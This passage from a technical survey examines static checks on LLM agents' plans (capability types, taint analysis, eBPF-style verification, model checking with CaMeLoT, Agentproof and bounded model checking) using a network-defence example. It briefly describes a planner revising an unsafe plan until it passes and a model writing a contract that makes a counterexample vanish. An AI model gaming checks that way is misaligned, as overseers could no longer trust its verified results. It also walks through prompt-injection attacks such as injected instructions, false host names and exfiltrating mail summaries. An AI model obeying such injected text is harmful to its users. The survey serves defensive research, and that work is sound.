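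Bouras and colleagues tested the same injected instructions under four arrangements, with 75 runs each. The attack succeeded in 47 runs without restrictions, in 46 with a fixed list of forbidden actions, in 33 with a policy tailored to the task but shared by all sub-agents, and in 3 with CapScope. The agents completed 68 of the 75 repairs with CapScope and 72 without restrictions. All runs used a single model and five small Python repair tasks, so the results may not carry over to larger jobs. Bouras and colleagues note that an attack can still succeed if a sub-agent has a wider permission than it needs, or if the injected text leads the coordinating agent to grant the permission the attacker wants.

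### The network-defence program with types

In the original network-defence program, a type checker cannot enforce R1, which requires approval before the program isolates anything other than a workstation. The test `role == "workstation"` compares two pieces of text, and an ordinary type checker learns nothing about `host` from the result. The tools have to change first. Following the pattern of the bibliography agent, a library could offer these three, where the vertical bar means "or":

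```python
look_up(name: HostName) -> Workstation | OtherHost
request_approval(host: OtherHost) -> ApprovedHost | Refusal
isolate_host(host: Workstation | ApprovedHost)
```

Only the library can create a `Workstation`, `OtherHost` or `ApprovedHost`. The plan language must enforce this, which ordinary Python does not. A plan must check which type `look_up` returned before it can isolate anything. If the planner model omits the approval request, the plan passes an `OtherHost` to `isolate_host`, and the checker rejects the plan. It also rejects a plan that gets approval for one server and then isolates another, because the second server is still an `OtherHost`. The checker thus enforces R1 for any number of alerts, provided the inventory and the approval tool work correctly.

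However, an `ApprovedHost` stays valid for the rest of the program. If someone reconnects the server, the plan could use the old approval to isolate it again. A block like TACIT's could limit how long the approval lasts, but the plan could still use it twice within the block.

Ordinary types can't enforce R2's limit of three isolations, because the call in the loop has the same type in the first round as in the fourth. A capture set can't enforce it either, because it records that a piece of code can isolate hosts but not how often. R3 requires the program to close or escalate every ticket, but ordinary types allow a program to obtain a ticket and never use it again.

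Some richer type systems can express such rules. With linear types, a program must use certain values exactly once, so it could not drop an open ticket. A program given three permits could also be made to give one up for each isolation. Graded types generalise this to other numbers of uses. Zhou and colleagues suggest both as extensions that could provide one-time authorisations and resource limits, but have not built them into their agent.

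A simpler solution is to move part of the work into the library. A function `with_ticket` could open a ticket, run a block of the plan's code and then close the ticket, or escalate it if the block fails. The plan would not need its own code to close the ticket. The function would also handle exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, which safe mode does not track in types. But it could not close the ticket if the block waited forever for an absent officer. The library could also count isolations and reject the fourth, but only at run time.

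The `Classified` wrapper fits this program badly. If the headquarters wraps the roles in its inventory to keep them secret, the plan must either isolate a host or ask for approval depending on a wrapped value. Only a pure function can read that value, and a pure function can't isolate a host or ask for approval, so a trusted tool would have to make the choice. The wrapper is much better suited to tasks that turn confidential text into other confidential text, such as summarising a report, than to tasks in which a secret determines the next action.

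### What type checks leave out

Odersky and colleagues exclude correctness, timing and external commands from TACIT's guarantee. A program can pass the check and still do the wrong thing with the tools it may use. A pure function could take longer when a secret has a certain value, so an observer who times it could learn one bit. External commands run outside Scala, where the only protection left is the list of allowed commands. Bouras and colleagues face a similar problem with an allowed test command, which loads and runs whatever code the project contains. Both groups recommend a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a process can reach. Likewise, if `isolate_host` starts a script on a firewall, the type checker's guarantee does not cover the script.

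Odersky and colleagues nevertheless make a broad claim for least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions it needs. They argue that an injection can do real harm only by sending private data to an unauthorised destination or by triggering a capability the agent does not hold. The false alert that makes the network-defence program isolate a healthy workstation is a counterexample. No private data leaves the headquarters, and the plan needs the isolation tool for its task. The types are also correct, since the machine is a `Workstation`.

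Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, gives a formal test that helps locate the problem. The test compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and reads untrusted text as data, but never obeys instructions in it. The agent passes if everything it does under attack is something the reference agent could also do, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest e-mail. If an instruction in the invoice makes the agent pay a second person as well, the agent fails, because the reference agent only ever makes one payment. But if the instruction changes the payee to Mallory, the agent passes, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice listed her as the payee.

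As with the changed payee, a reference agent given the false alert would also isolate the healthy workstation, because the plan uses the alert to choose which host to isolate. Dongol's test therefore does not count this as a successful injection, and he attributes the weakness to the plan. CapScope's division of labour would not remove this weakness either, because it keeps an injected instruction away from a tool that its reader does not need, and here the tool's argument has to come from the untrusted text.

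Tighter permissions would still limit the damage. If the plan held capabilities only for the 20 workstations in one office, a false alert could not affect the rest of the headquarters, though the intruder could choose which of those 20 the plan acts on. A permission for the compromised host alone would solve the problem, but whoever grants it would already have to know which host that is, and the agent is reading the alerts to find out.

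## Static analysis of where data can flow

Ordinary types cannot enforce R2, the limit of three isolations, but a checker can track the program's values instead. Static analysis does this without running the program. It computes facts that hold on every run, such as "this number never exceeds three" or "this argument never derives from an alert".

### Following a count round the loop

Abstract interpretation, the standard theory behind such analyses, replaces each value with a description of all the values it could have, such as an interval. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives two examples. If a variable lies in [2, 6], adding 10 puts it in [12, 16]. If it lies in [5, 15], a branch that runs only when it is greater than 10 narrows it to [11, 15]. An operation on intervals is sound if its result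 includes every number the real operation could produce. The result may also include numbers that never occur, and these can cause false alarms.

To check R2, the checker can keep an interval for the number of calls to `isolate_host`. Before the loop, the interval is [0, 0]. One round of the original program isolates one host, or none if a human refuses, so the count after the first round lies in [0, 1]. The number of alerts is unknown before execution, so the interval for the start of a round has to cover the counts after every earlier round as well. It grows to [0, 2], [0, 3], [0, 4] and so on. Analysers stop this by widening, which means that when a bound keeps growing, they replace it with infinity. The resulting interval, from zero to infinity, covers every run but doesn't prove R2, so the checker correctly rejects the program.

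No cleverer analysis could prove R2 for this program. The program itself has to limit the count, as in this shortened version, which asks for approval every time:

```python
isolated = 0
for alert in get_open_alerts():
    if isolated < 3:
        host = ask_reader("Which host is concerned?", alert, HostName)
        if request_approval(host):
            isolate_host(host)
            isolated = isolated + 1
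```

The interval for `isolated` again grows from [0, 0], but it stops at [0, 3]. Inside the first `if`, the variable lies in [0, 2], so adding one gives at most 3. An analyser that widened to infinity too early would miss this bound, so it should first try constants that appear in the program, such as 3.

That proves a limit on the variable, but R2 is about the calls, and separate intervals for the two numbers do not show that they are equal. The checker can solve this by also tracking their difference, which is zero at the start of every round. If the planner model left out the last line, the difference would grow without limit and the checker would reject the plan.

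### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux already analyses untrusted eBPF programs each time someone loads them. These programs run inside the kernel, where one bad memory access could crash the machine, so a verifier in the kernel has to accept each program before it runs. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the verifier checks that the program accesses memory safely, has bounded control flow, and terminates on every input.

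The verifier also records each lock or other resource that a program acquires, and rejects the program if any path ends with one still held (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*). A checker for control programs could track open tickets in the same way, which would establish R3 for every run that ends.

The verifier goes through the compiled program one instruction at a time, updating its description of each register, a slot that holds a number or a memory address. If it can't rule out either direction at a branch, it copies its descriptions, narrows each copy to fit the condition, and explores both paths. It goes through each round of a loop separately, so a loop of 20 rounds with a single two-way branch in its body has more than a million paths. The verifier therefore saves its descriptions at certain points and abandons a path that reaches a state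 equivalent to one it has already found safe. If it still hits its limit on instructions examined, it rejects the program, even if the program is safe.

The verifier also rejects safe programs because its intervals do not record how values are related. Cai and colleagues describe a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is in [0, 800]. The second starts at position *u* and has at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it always fits. But the verifier keeps separate intervals for the start and the length, both [0, 800]. Adding them gives [0, 1600], which extends past the end of the buffer, so the verifier rejects the program. Newer systems let the person loading the program supply a proof for such cases.

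Vishwanathan and colleagues address another cause of false alarms: the verifier analyzes paths that no run can take. It describes each register with four intervals and a pattern of known and unknown bits. Suppose a register's interval is [0, 15], but its bits show that it holds exactly 15. No run can then take a branch that requires the register to be at most 10. An older version of the verifier looked only at the interval, narrowed it to [0, 10] and continued along the branch. When it combined this interval with the bits, it got a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. It then discarded its bounds for the register and could reject the program because of code that never runs.

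In one case, the verifier rejected valid networking programs when a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its connectivity. Vishwanathan and colleagues address this problem with a fast test for whether the verifier's five descriptions of a value have any number in common. If they don't, the verifier drops the path. The test adds 1.48% overhead on average, and Linux has adopted the test's central operation.

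Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections by the eBPF verifier to find out why it rejects programs (*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*). The program had a bug in 191 cases. In the other 44, the source code was correct and the rejection came from the compiler (18), the environment (14) or limits of the verifier (12). The cases came from developers' reports and the kernel's tests, so they do not show how often the verifier rejects correct programs in general.

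Zheng and colleagues also asked three language models, none of them among the strongest available, to repair 75 rejected programs. Given the verifier's log, the best of the three repaired 37% on the first attempt. The models' success rates rose by 11 to 21 percentage points when they instead received a message showing where the program had lost the required proof. A planner model would probably benefit from similar messages.

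An error in the verifier can let an unsafe program into the kernel, which is worse than a false alarm. Researchers have found such errors, and the verifier's code is large and changes with every kernel release. Formal proofs now cover its arithmetic and branch operations, but in 2024 Gbadamosi and colleagues still described the soundness of the whole verifier as an open research problem.

The verifier protects the kernel but doesn't check a program's purpose. Gbadamosi and colleagues' introductory example is a program that discards all incoming traffic that uses UDP, a common internet protocol. It is safe for the kernel, but on the wrong server it would cut off a service that people need.

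### Taint analysis

The same method can track where values come from. Taint analysis replaces each value with a label, in the simplest case "trusted" or "tainted", and labels a result "tainted" if any of its inputs is tainted. Nikolaou and colleagues use four trust levels in CaMeLoT and assign the lowest to the reader model's answers.

In the original network-defence program, the alerts are tainted because an intruder may have written parts of them. The reader model extracts `host` from an alert, so `host` is tainted too. The role comes from a trusted inventory, but the program looks it up by the tainted host name, so a cautious analysis also marks `role` as tainted. The program then passes the tainted host name to `isolate_host`.

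Data can also influence an action without being passed to it. Whether the program isolates a host without approval depends on `role`, and the number of rounds depends on the alerts. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, present a checker that takes these influences into account. Its planner model writes a complete plan in a small JSON-based language, and the checker goes through the plan once before any tool runs. It keeps a label for the control context, meaning the decisions that lead to the current step, and combines it with the labels of the arguments. If trust and secrecy each form a simple ranking, a tool call must satisfy two conditions:

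- **Integrity:** The trust level that the tool requires ≤ the lowest trust level among the context and the arguments.
- **Confidentiality:** The highest secrecy level among the context and the arguments ≤ the level that the tool may receive.

This program calls `isolate_host` inside a loop over tainted alerts. If `isolate_host` requires trusted inputs, SPA's integrity condition would therefore block the call, even if the officer had supplied the host name.

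SPA's language also prevents the leak that Garby, Gordon and Sands found in CaMeL, in which an unchanged variable reveals a secret condition. A plan can set a variable only once, and variables set inside a branch disappear when the branch ends. These rules also stop a plan from keeping a counter, so SPA would have to leave R2 to a tool or a run-time monitor.

### Meijer's rule for e-mail

Taint rules are easiest to apply when the policy can forbid a flow outright. Meijer gives such a rule for the agent that fetches and summarises a user's e-mail. Data from the source, the result of `fetch_email`, must not reach the sink, the `body` argument of `send_email`, when the recipient is outside the company's domain.

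Meijer suggests checking the workflow with CodeQL, a tool for querying program code like a database. If a manipulated tool description has added a step that mails the summary to an outsider, the query finds a path from source to sink, running from the fetched mail through the summariser to the body of the outgoing message. The recipient's address is written in the workflow, so the checker can detect that it is outside the company and reject the plan.

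The query finds this path only if it treats the summary as derived from the mail. If the summariser calls a language model, that dependency can't be read from the code, so somebody has to declare it. The rule also covers only the tools it names. The summary could still leave the company if the agent could share documents with outsiders through a tool the rule doesn't name.

A list of permitted recipients would also stop this attack, but it would block a harmless message to an outsider, such as "I'll be ten minutes late", which Meijer's rule allows because it contains nothing from the mailbox. Nor would the list restrict the contents of a message to a permitted address. normalform-ai's *Guardians Synergies*, a developer's design note, makes this point when it compares an open-source implementation of Meijer's proposal, which has taint rules, with a system that so far lacks them.

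If the recipient's address is known only at run time, the checker must either assume it may be outside the company and reject the plan, or leave the condition to a run-time check. Meijer compares this to Java and .NET, which check array indices only at run time.

### Forbidding or permitting tainted arguments

In the network-defence program, forbidding tainted arguments to `isolate_host` would stop the agent from doing its task, but allowing them would let an intruder choose which host is isolated.

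Forbidding such flows reduced the share of the AgentDojo benchmark's 97 tasks that Girrens and Wang's agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checker rejected about 53% of the plans, usually because a plan passed the output of one tool to another that required more trustworthy data. SPA also never gives the planner model a second attempt, because the model could otherwise keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed. This rule probably makes the drop in completed tasks larger, and the small model that wrote the plans may do so too.

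The check added little security in this test because writing the plan before reading any data had already stopped nearly all the attacks. Four of 949 attacks succeeded without the check, and none succeeded with it. But AgentDojo's attacks mostly consist of injected instructions, so this result may not hold for attacks that only supply false data, such as a false host name.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In 78 tasks, the attacker replaced a value with a false one of the right type, such as the address of a similarly named sender. The attacks succeeded against unprotected agents built on two different models in 43.6% and 38.5% of cases. Restricting the reader model's answer to an e-mail address would not prevent the address attack, because the attacker's address is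 also a valid answer.

### Endorsement

Endorsement, a trusted check that changes a value's label from tainted to trusted, resolves the dilemma. Seip and colleagues require that the value influence the check only by matching or not matching. First, a component that has not seen the value uses only trusted sources to work out what to expect, which may be one value, a list of values or a pattern. Ordinary software then compares the value with that expectation. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but can't get a value of their own choosing accepted. Asking a second language model whether the value looks right would not meet this requirement, because the value could contain text that causes the model to accept it.

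No attack succeeded when Seip and colleagues tested agents with endorsement. On the 78 tasks with false values, these protected agents completed 50.9% and 69.2%, while the unprotected agents completed 53.4% and 60.3%. But on 99 harmless tasks, the protected agents completed only about half, while the unprotected agents completed over 90%. In many of the failed tasks, the agent needed information that no independent source could confirm. Seip and colleagues also treated the code-sharing site GitHub as a trusted reference, even though its users can write to it, because some tasks would otherwise have been impossible.

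The security of endorsement therefore depends on the quality of the check. For `isolate_host`, an inventory lookup would reject invented names, but the intruder could still name any real workstation. A better check would accept a host only if a separate network sensor had recently flagged it. This would work unless the intruder could trigger the sensor, for example by sending suspicious traffic to a healthy workstation.

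The officer could also confirm each host. *PerMIT* (2026) treats a user's confirmation as an endorsement of one value for one tool, and its rules do not cover combinations, order or timing. An officer might approve isolating a server in the morning and its backup in the afternoon without noticing that the two actions together shut down a service. *PerMIT* also acknowledges that what an agent displays can influence what the user types next, and the system then treats that input as trusted.

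A static checker can prove that a plan endorses every host name before isolating the host, but it assumes that the endorsement is adequate. *APPA* (2026) therefore counts functions that raise a value's trust as part of the trusted computing base. In the formal language of Garby and colleagues, endorsement changes only a value's label, and it has no effect if untrusted data decided whether the program would reach the endorsement. Under such a rule, an endorsement inside the loop over tainted alerts would leave the host name tainted. One solution is to label the parts of an alert separately, so that the list of alerts, which the monitoring system creates, counts as trusted while the text in each alert does not. Girrens and Wang suggest labels for individual fields to make SPA less restrictive.

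An untainted value may still be the wrong one. The mail server's name comes from a trusted source, the headquarters' inventory, but a request to deal with the open alerts does not authorise the agent to isolate that server. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) therefore compares important arguments with the user's intent as well as checking their source. This blocked values that a source check alone would accept. But when the system could not trace or identify a destination, only 46.7% of harmless tasks succeeded without human confirmation, compared with 93.3% when a human could confirm. The tests also supplied the user's intent in a correct, machine-readable form, whereas an officer's request would first have to be translated into one.

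## Model checking every path through a plan

Data-flow analysis establishes facts about single points in a program, such as that the host name passed to `isolate_host` may be tainted. R1 and R3 govern the order of actions. Approval has to come before some isolations, and closing or escalating a ticket has to come after opening it. Model checking suits such rules. The checker turns the program into a finite state machine, a limited number of states and the possible steps between them, and tests each rule on every path through the machine.

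### States, paths and temporal rules

A state records which step the program has reached, plus any facts the rules need, such as whether a ticket is open. The machine for the network-defence program opens the ticket, fetches the alerts, and then reaches the top of the loop. From there it either goes to `close_ticket` or enters the loop body, where the paths divide according to the host's role and the human's answer before returning to the top. The number of paths is unlimited, but the machine needs only about ten program steps because every round of the loop repeats the same ones.

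Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. With ten such facts, each program step could have up to 1,024 states. This growth is the main weakness of model checking. Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied model checking to realistic long tasks for agents, in which a plan may involve hundreds of actions. A ten-line control program is far smaller than such a plan.

Rules about order need four temporal operators:

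- **X p** ("next"): p holds in the next state.
- **F p** ("eventually"): p holds now or in some later state.
- **G p** ("always"): p holds now and in every later state.
- **p U q** ("until"): q eventually holds, and p holds in every state before that.

Computation tree logic (CTL) puts a letter in front of each operator, A for "on all paths" or E for "on some path". R1 and R3 then look like this, where the arrow means "implies":

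```
R1: AG(isolate_host → workstation or approved)
R3: AG(open_ticket → AF(close_ticket or escalate_ticket))
```

To test an AG rule, the checker starts from the first state and follows every step until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the rule, the path to that state is a counterexample. For AF p, it can work backwards by marking the states in which p holds, then marking any state whose next states are all marked until nothing changes. From an unmarked state, some path avoids p forever, usually by going round a cycle. Both searches end because the machine has a finite number of states.

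### How CaMeLoT checks a plan

CaMeLoT applies this method to the plans that CaMeL's planner model writes. Its main example is an agent in a security operations centre, an office that handles intrusion alerts.

The software first parses the plan into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit together. It then divides the plan into four types of region: tool calls, assignments, conditionals and loops. Each type has a standard form in the state machine. A tool call becomes one state, a conditional splits into two branches that later merge, and a loop has an entry, a body and an exit. If one tool call contains another as an argument, the software extracts the inner call first.

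The software then labels the states with facts for the rules. One group of facts concerns provenance, meaning where each value came from. Nikolaou and colleagues put the sources in this order, from most to least trustworthy:

1. constants in the plan
2. values from the user's request
3. outputs of external tools
4. answers from the reader model

A value derived from several sources gets the least trustworthy of their labels. Other facts record what the plan has already done. For example, "approval requested" becomes true when the plan calls the approval tool, and it stays true. The machine needs such facts because a state does not otherwise record how the program reached it.

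A program called nuXmv does the model checking. It is symbolic, which means it uses logical formulas to represent whole sets of states instead of listing each state. According to *The nuXmv model checker*, a web page from FBK, the Italian research institute that develops it, its engine for finite machines relies on SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a formula true. If every rule holds, CaMeL runs the plan with its usual run-time checks. Otherwise, nuXmv returns a counterexample.

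In one example, a plan reads a chat channel, asks the reader model for Bob's e-mail address and sends a message to that address. The rule forbids calling the message tool with an untrusted recipient. The state machine has five states in sequence: the start, the three calls and the end. In the fourth state, the plan calls the message tool with an untrusted recipient, so nuXmv returns the path up to that point. CaMeLoT turns the path into a repair prompt that gives the planner model the broken rule, a simplified account of the path and general instructions for fixing the plan. The planner then writes a new plan and nuXmv checks it, repeating until a plan passes or the attempt limit is reached.

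A repair prompt at this stage is safer than one sent after a failed run. No tool has returned any data yet, so the prompt cannot contain an instruction that an intruder hid in an alert. However, the planner could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed. SPA avoids this risk by allowing no second attempt.

### Tests against CaMeL's policies

The first experiment measured how many of CaMeL's run-time policies CaMeLoT could apply before execution. Nikolaou and colleagues translated the 28 policies for AgentDojo's four sets of tasks into CTL and fully covered 22 of them. The other six depend on facts that exist only during the run.

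They then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. In 22 tasks, both systems permitted a plan that failed to do what the user wanted. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75 tasks, with 42 successes and 17 rejections. Nine tasks succeeded only with CaMeLoT, mostly because CaMeL blocked a call based on run-time facts, such as who could read a file. This difference does not matter much for security, since CaMeL still applies those checks after CaMeLoT accepts a plan.

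In the remaining seven cases, the task succeeded only with CaMeL. Most of these are probably false alarms. CaMeLoT marks a value as tainted whenever it can't determine in advance where the value came from, and six of the seven cases are office tasks, where it can't do so for most tools' outputs. If all seven are false alarms, CaMeLoT wrongly stopped one in seven of the 49 tasks that CaMeL completed.

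The second experiment tested rules about whole plans. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan for the security operations centre and seven rules, then altered the plan seven times to break each rule once. Among other things, the rules required the agent to:

- confirm the host before isolating it
- request human approval before isolating a host, blocking an address or disabling an account
- resolve or escalate every ticket it creates
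- isolate the host at some point

The last of these guards against an attacker who persuades the agent to do nothing. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans. A simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only taint caught one, which blocked an internet address taken from a language model's output. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this gap because they had chosen rules that CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express.

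In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans from requests meant to produce bad ones. In one request, the user says time is short and tells the agent to skip the approval and isolate a workstation. CaMeLoT caught the bad plans in all four tests, and the simplified CaMeL caught none. Such requests are likely in a headquarters under attack, where a hurried officer may ask for something the standing rules forbid. A further experiment covered rules that software extracts from the user's own request.

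The safe plan in the second experiment is eight calls in a row, with no branches or loops. The experiment therefore shows that CaMeLoT detects missing and misplaced steps, but gives little evidence of how many correct plans with branches and loops CaMeLoT would reject.

### The cost of dropping conditions

CaMeLoT's state machine omits the conditions of branches. For example, it allows both branches of `if role == "workstation"`, whatever the value of `role`. This keeps the machine small, but it adds paths that no run can take and loses the reason for taking a branch.

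In the network-defence program, that reason is what makes the plan obey R1. The program isolates workstations directly and asks for approval for everything else. CaMeLoT's machine has no fact for the host's role, so the closest rule it can check is that the program must request approval before any isolation. It then finds this path:

```
open_ticket → get_open_alerts → ask_reader → look_up_role → isolate_host
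```

The path contains no request for approval, so CaMeLoT rejects the plan. In a real run, the program takes this path only if the host is a workstation, which R1 allows. The planner model would probably respond to the repair prompt with a plan that requests approval for every host. That plan would pass, but an officer would have to approve each workstation while the intrusion continued.

Nikolaou and colleagues compare their repair loop to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique in model checking. In that technique, the checker first tests whether the real program can follow the counterexample. If it can't, the checker adds the missing detail to the machine and tries again, leaving the program unchanged. CaMeLoT changes the program instead. This works well if the plan is wrong, but after a false alarm it makes a correct plan worse.

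The missing detail can also hide real violations. The approval rule in the second experiment requires only that the plan has called the approval tool. It does not require that a human said yes. Even the safe plan ignores the tool's answer and isolates the host in the very next step, as the following excerpt shows in simplified form:

```python
request_ir_approval(ticket)
isolate_host(confirmed)
resolve_incident(ticket)
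```

This plan is safe only if the approval tool stops the run when a human refuses. The history fact also doesn't record which host the request was for. A plan could request approval for one server before the loop and then isolate every server in the headquarters. CaMeLoT would accept that plan because "approval requested" would remain true throughout, although the plan clearly breaks R1.

A more detailed machine could solve both problems. It could track the facts "this host is a workstation" and "a human approved this host", setting them in the matching branches and clearing them whenever `host` changes. The network-defence program would then pass, and the plan with a single approval would fail. As future work, Nikolaou and colleagues suggest the more general improvement of describing what each tool requires and guarantees instead of treating it as a black box.

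### Loops and the open ticket

Loops cause a different false alarm when the rule is a liveness property such as R3. At the top of a loop, CaMeLoT's machine can either leave or start another round, with no limit on the number of rounds. One path therefore stays in the loop forever and never reaches `close_ticket`. In the backward search for AF, the checker marks `close_ticket`, but it can't mark the top of the loop or the loop body because each has to wait for the other. It therefore reports that R3 fails, even though the real loop ends when the alerts run out.

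Model checkers usually handle this with a fairness constraint, which excludes paths that stay in the loop forever. The CaMeLoT paper does not mention one, and the second experiment could not reveal the problem because its plans had no loops. As the paper describes it, CaMeLoT would reject the network-defence program for breaking R3.

If the restricted plan language guarantees that every loop ends, the checker can instead interpret R3 over finite runs only. It then only needs to search forward for a run that ends with an open ticket. *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, by Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues, discusses this finite-run variant of temporal logic alongside the usual one.

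The machine also leaves out some real ways of breaking R3. Every tool call in it leads to the next step, so no path has `request_approval` waiting forever. The standard pieces, as Nikolaou and colleagues describe them, also have no exit for a tool error that ends the run. A checker could add one to each tool call, but many plans would then fail R3 unless the interpreter escalated open tickets after an error.

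### Agentproof and fixed workflows

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks workflows that developers write in advance with common software for building agents. It extracts a graph of the workflow's steps, including model calls, tool calls and points where a human decides. The tool runs before deployment, not on each request, but the same analysis could apply to a new control program.

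Agentproof turns each rule into a small state machine, called an automaton, with a "violated" state. The checker then follows the workflow and the automaton together from their first states, and each step in the workflow may also move the automaton. If the checker reaches any combination of workflow step and automaton state that includes "violated", some path through the graph breaks the rule. A workflow with 12 steps and an automaton with two states have at most 24 combinations, the largest number in the study.

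Other checks use only the graph. To test whether a human always decides before a sensitive tool runs, Agentproof deletes all the human steps and checks whether any path to the tool remains. On the network-defence program, this check would produce the same false alarm as CaMeLoT, because the direct path for workstations would remain. Agentproof also treats every branch as possible, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

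The researchers wrote 18 workflows for the evaluation and included typical mistakes. Agentproof found structural defects in five of them. In one, an e-mail agent drafts a reply to non-urgent mail but has no step for sending it. Ten workflows had no human step, though some of these did tasks too harmless to need one. The checker also found a missing review step that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed. Because the researchers planted the defects, the results show that the checks work but not how common such defects are in practice.

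All 15 rules that Xavier and colleagues wrote fit Agentproof's rule language, but its "eventually" is weaker than CTL's. For a rule of the form "after a, eventually b", the automaton reports a violation only if a occurs again before b. This avoids the false alarm about endless loops, but a plan that opens one ticket and never closes it would pass. Another form requires b within a fixed number of steps, but no fixed number suits a loop over an unknown number of alerts.

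One of the 15 rules is meant to ensure that a human approves each deployment, but it reads "after deploy, eventually approve", which puts the approval after the deployment. A workflow that deploys once without any approval also obeys the rule under the automaton's definition. So the fact that a rule fits the language is not good evidence that it expresses what its author intended.

### Bounded model checking

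Bounded model checking keeps the conditions that CaMeLoT drops, but examines only a limited number of rounds of each loop. The checker replaces each loop with k copies of its body, a step known as unrolling. It then gives a solver a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some run within those k rounds breaks the rule.

For R2, the limit of three isolations, the formula needs three yes-or-no variables for each round i of the loop:

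- a<sub>i</sub>: there is an i-th alert
- w<sub>i</sub>: the host it concerns is a workstation
- p<sub>i</sub>: a human approves the isolation

The program isolates a host in round i exactly when x<sub>i</sub> is true:

x<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> and (w<sub>i</sub> or p<sub>i</sub>)

R2 fails within k rounds if at least four of x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub> are true. With k = 3, there are only three of them, so the formula has no solution and the checker finds no violation. With k = 4, all four must be true. The solver can satisfy this by setting every a<sub>i</sub> and w<sub>i</sub> to true, which describes a run with four alerts about four workstations. The program has 121 paths with four alerts or fewer, and 16 of them break R2. The solver needs to find only one, and its solution gives the planner model the exact run that breaks the rule.

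The result for k = 3 could easily mislead someone into thinking that the program obeys R2. An unwinding assertion prevents this. After the last copy of the loop body, the checker adds the claim that the loop has finished, which for k = 3 means that there is no fourth alert. The solver tries to refute this claim too, and it succeeds because nothing in the program rules out a fourth alert. Checking three rounds is therefore not enough to prove R2.

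If the planner model rewrites the program to process only the first three alerts, the unwinding assertion holds for k = 3. The search then covers every possible run, so finding no violation proves that there is none. Such a proof is always possible in languages such as MiniSpec, where every loop has a fixed number of rounds. The version of the program that counts its isolations can still process any number of alerts, so the unwinding assertion fails for every k. This version obeys R2, and interval analysis proves it, but bounded model checking alone never can.

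R1 causes no false alarm here. To violate it in round i, the plan would have to isolate a non-workstation host without human approval, which means x<sub>i</sub> would be true while w<sub>i</sub> and p<sub>i</sub> were both false. The definition of x<sub>i</sub> makes that impossible. The checker therefore accepts the direct isolation of workstations, which CaMeLoT rejects, though its result covers only the rounds it has unrolled.

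### Solvers and the exponential-time hypothesis

Finding values that make such a formula true is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. In the standard version, 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a given value. Until October 2026, many results in computer science relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it with faster algorithms, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

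The refutation has not made plans any easier to check. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination of values unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses (the individual conditions), which is more than any computer could store.

Practical solvers use a different method, conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a condition that rules out that combination. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will never beat this method. Practical solvers are often fast but can take extremely long on some formulas, so a checker needs a time limit. To remain sound, it has to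 reject any plan for which the solver gives no answer in time.

### BMC-Agent and the code behind the tools

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, use language models to prepare ordinary software for a bounded model checker. Their system, BMC-Agent, works on C and Rust code rather than agents' plans, but it could check the tools that plans call. A proof about a plan assumes that `isolate_host` does what its description says, and an error in the tool's code would undermine that assumption.

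Large programs are too big for a single formula, so BMC-Agent checks one function at a time. For each function, a language model proposes a contract stating what must hold before a call and what the function then guarantees. In one example, a function reads four bytes from a memory address. The model's first contract requires that the address not be empty. The checker finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are available, and the model tightens the contract to require four readable bytes. The function then passes, and BMC-Agent uses the contract in place of the function's code when checking its callers.

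On 29 tests based on Linux device drivers, each with an error that some run can reach, the model checker CBMC found ten of the errors on its own. BMC-Agent, which uses CBMC, found the same ten and eight more. On 27 tasks from a smaller library, the two produced identical results. The advantage therefore seems to come from dividing up large programs, so a control program of ten lines would probably not benefit.

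BMC-Agent has also found errors in widely used software. Sun and colleagues proposed 42 fixes for Linux based on its reports, and the maintainers had accepted 14 by 23 November 2026. The researchers confirmed another 68 defects in 11 other projects by reading the code. But the solver's counterexamples were not always real bugs. In an operating system written largely with language models, BMC-Agent reported 43 problems, and manual review confirmed 21. The main difficulty was deciding whether the conditions in a counterexample could occur in the real system.

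A function that passes is safe only within the chosen bound and under its contract. A language model could therefore make a counterexample disappear by proposing a contract that excludes the dangerous input. BMC-Agent guards against this by using the solver to test whether existing callers respect the new condition. It cannot test callers that do not exist yet, which include every new control program. Suppose `isolate_host` handles host names of up to 63 characters correctly and all existing callers respect that limit. A new plan that gives it a longer name from the reader model could still trigger the error, so a checker would have to test each new plan against the tool's contract.

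## Proving tool contracts and policies with an automatic solver

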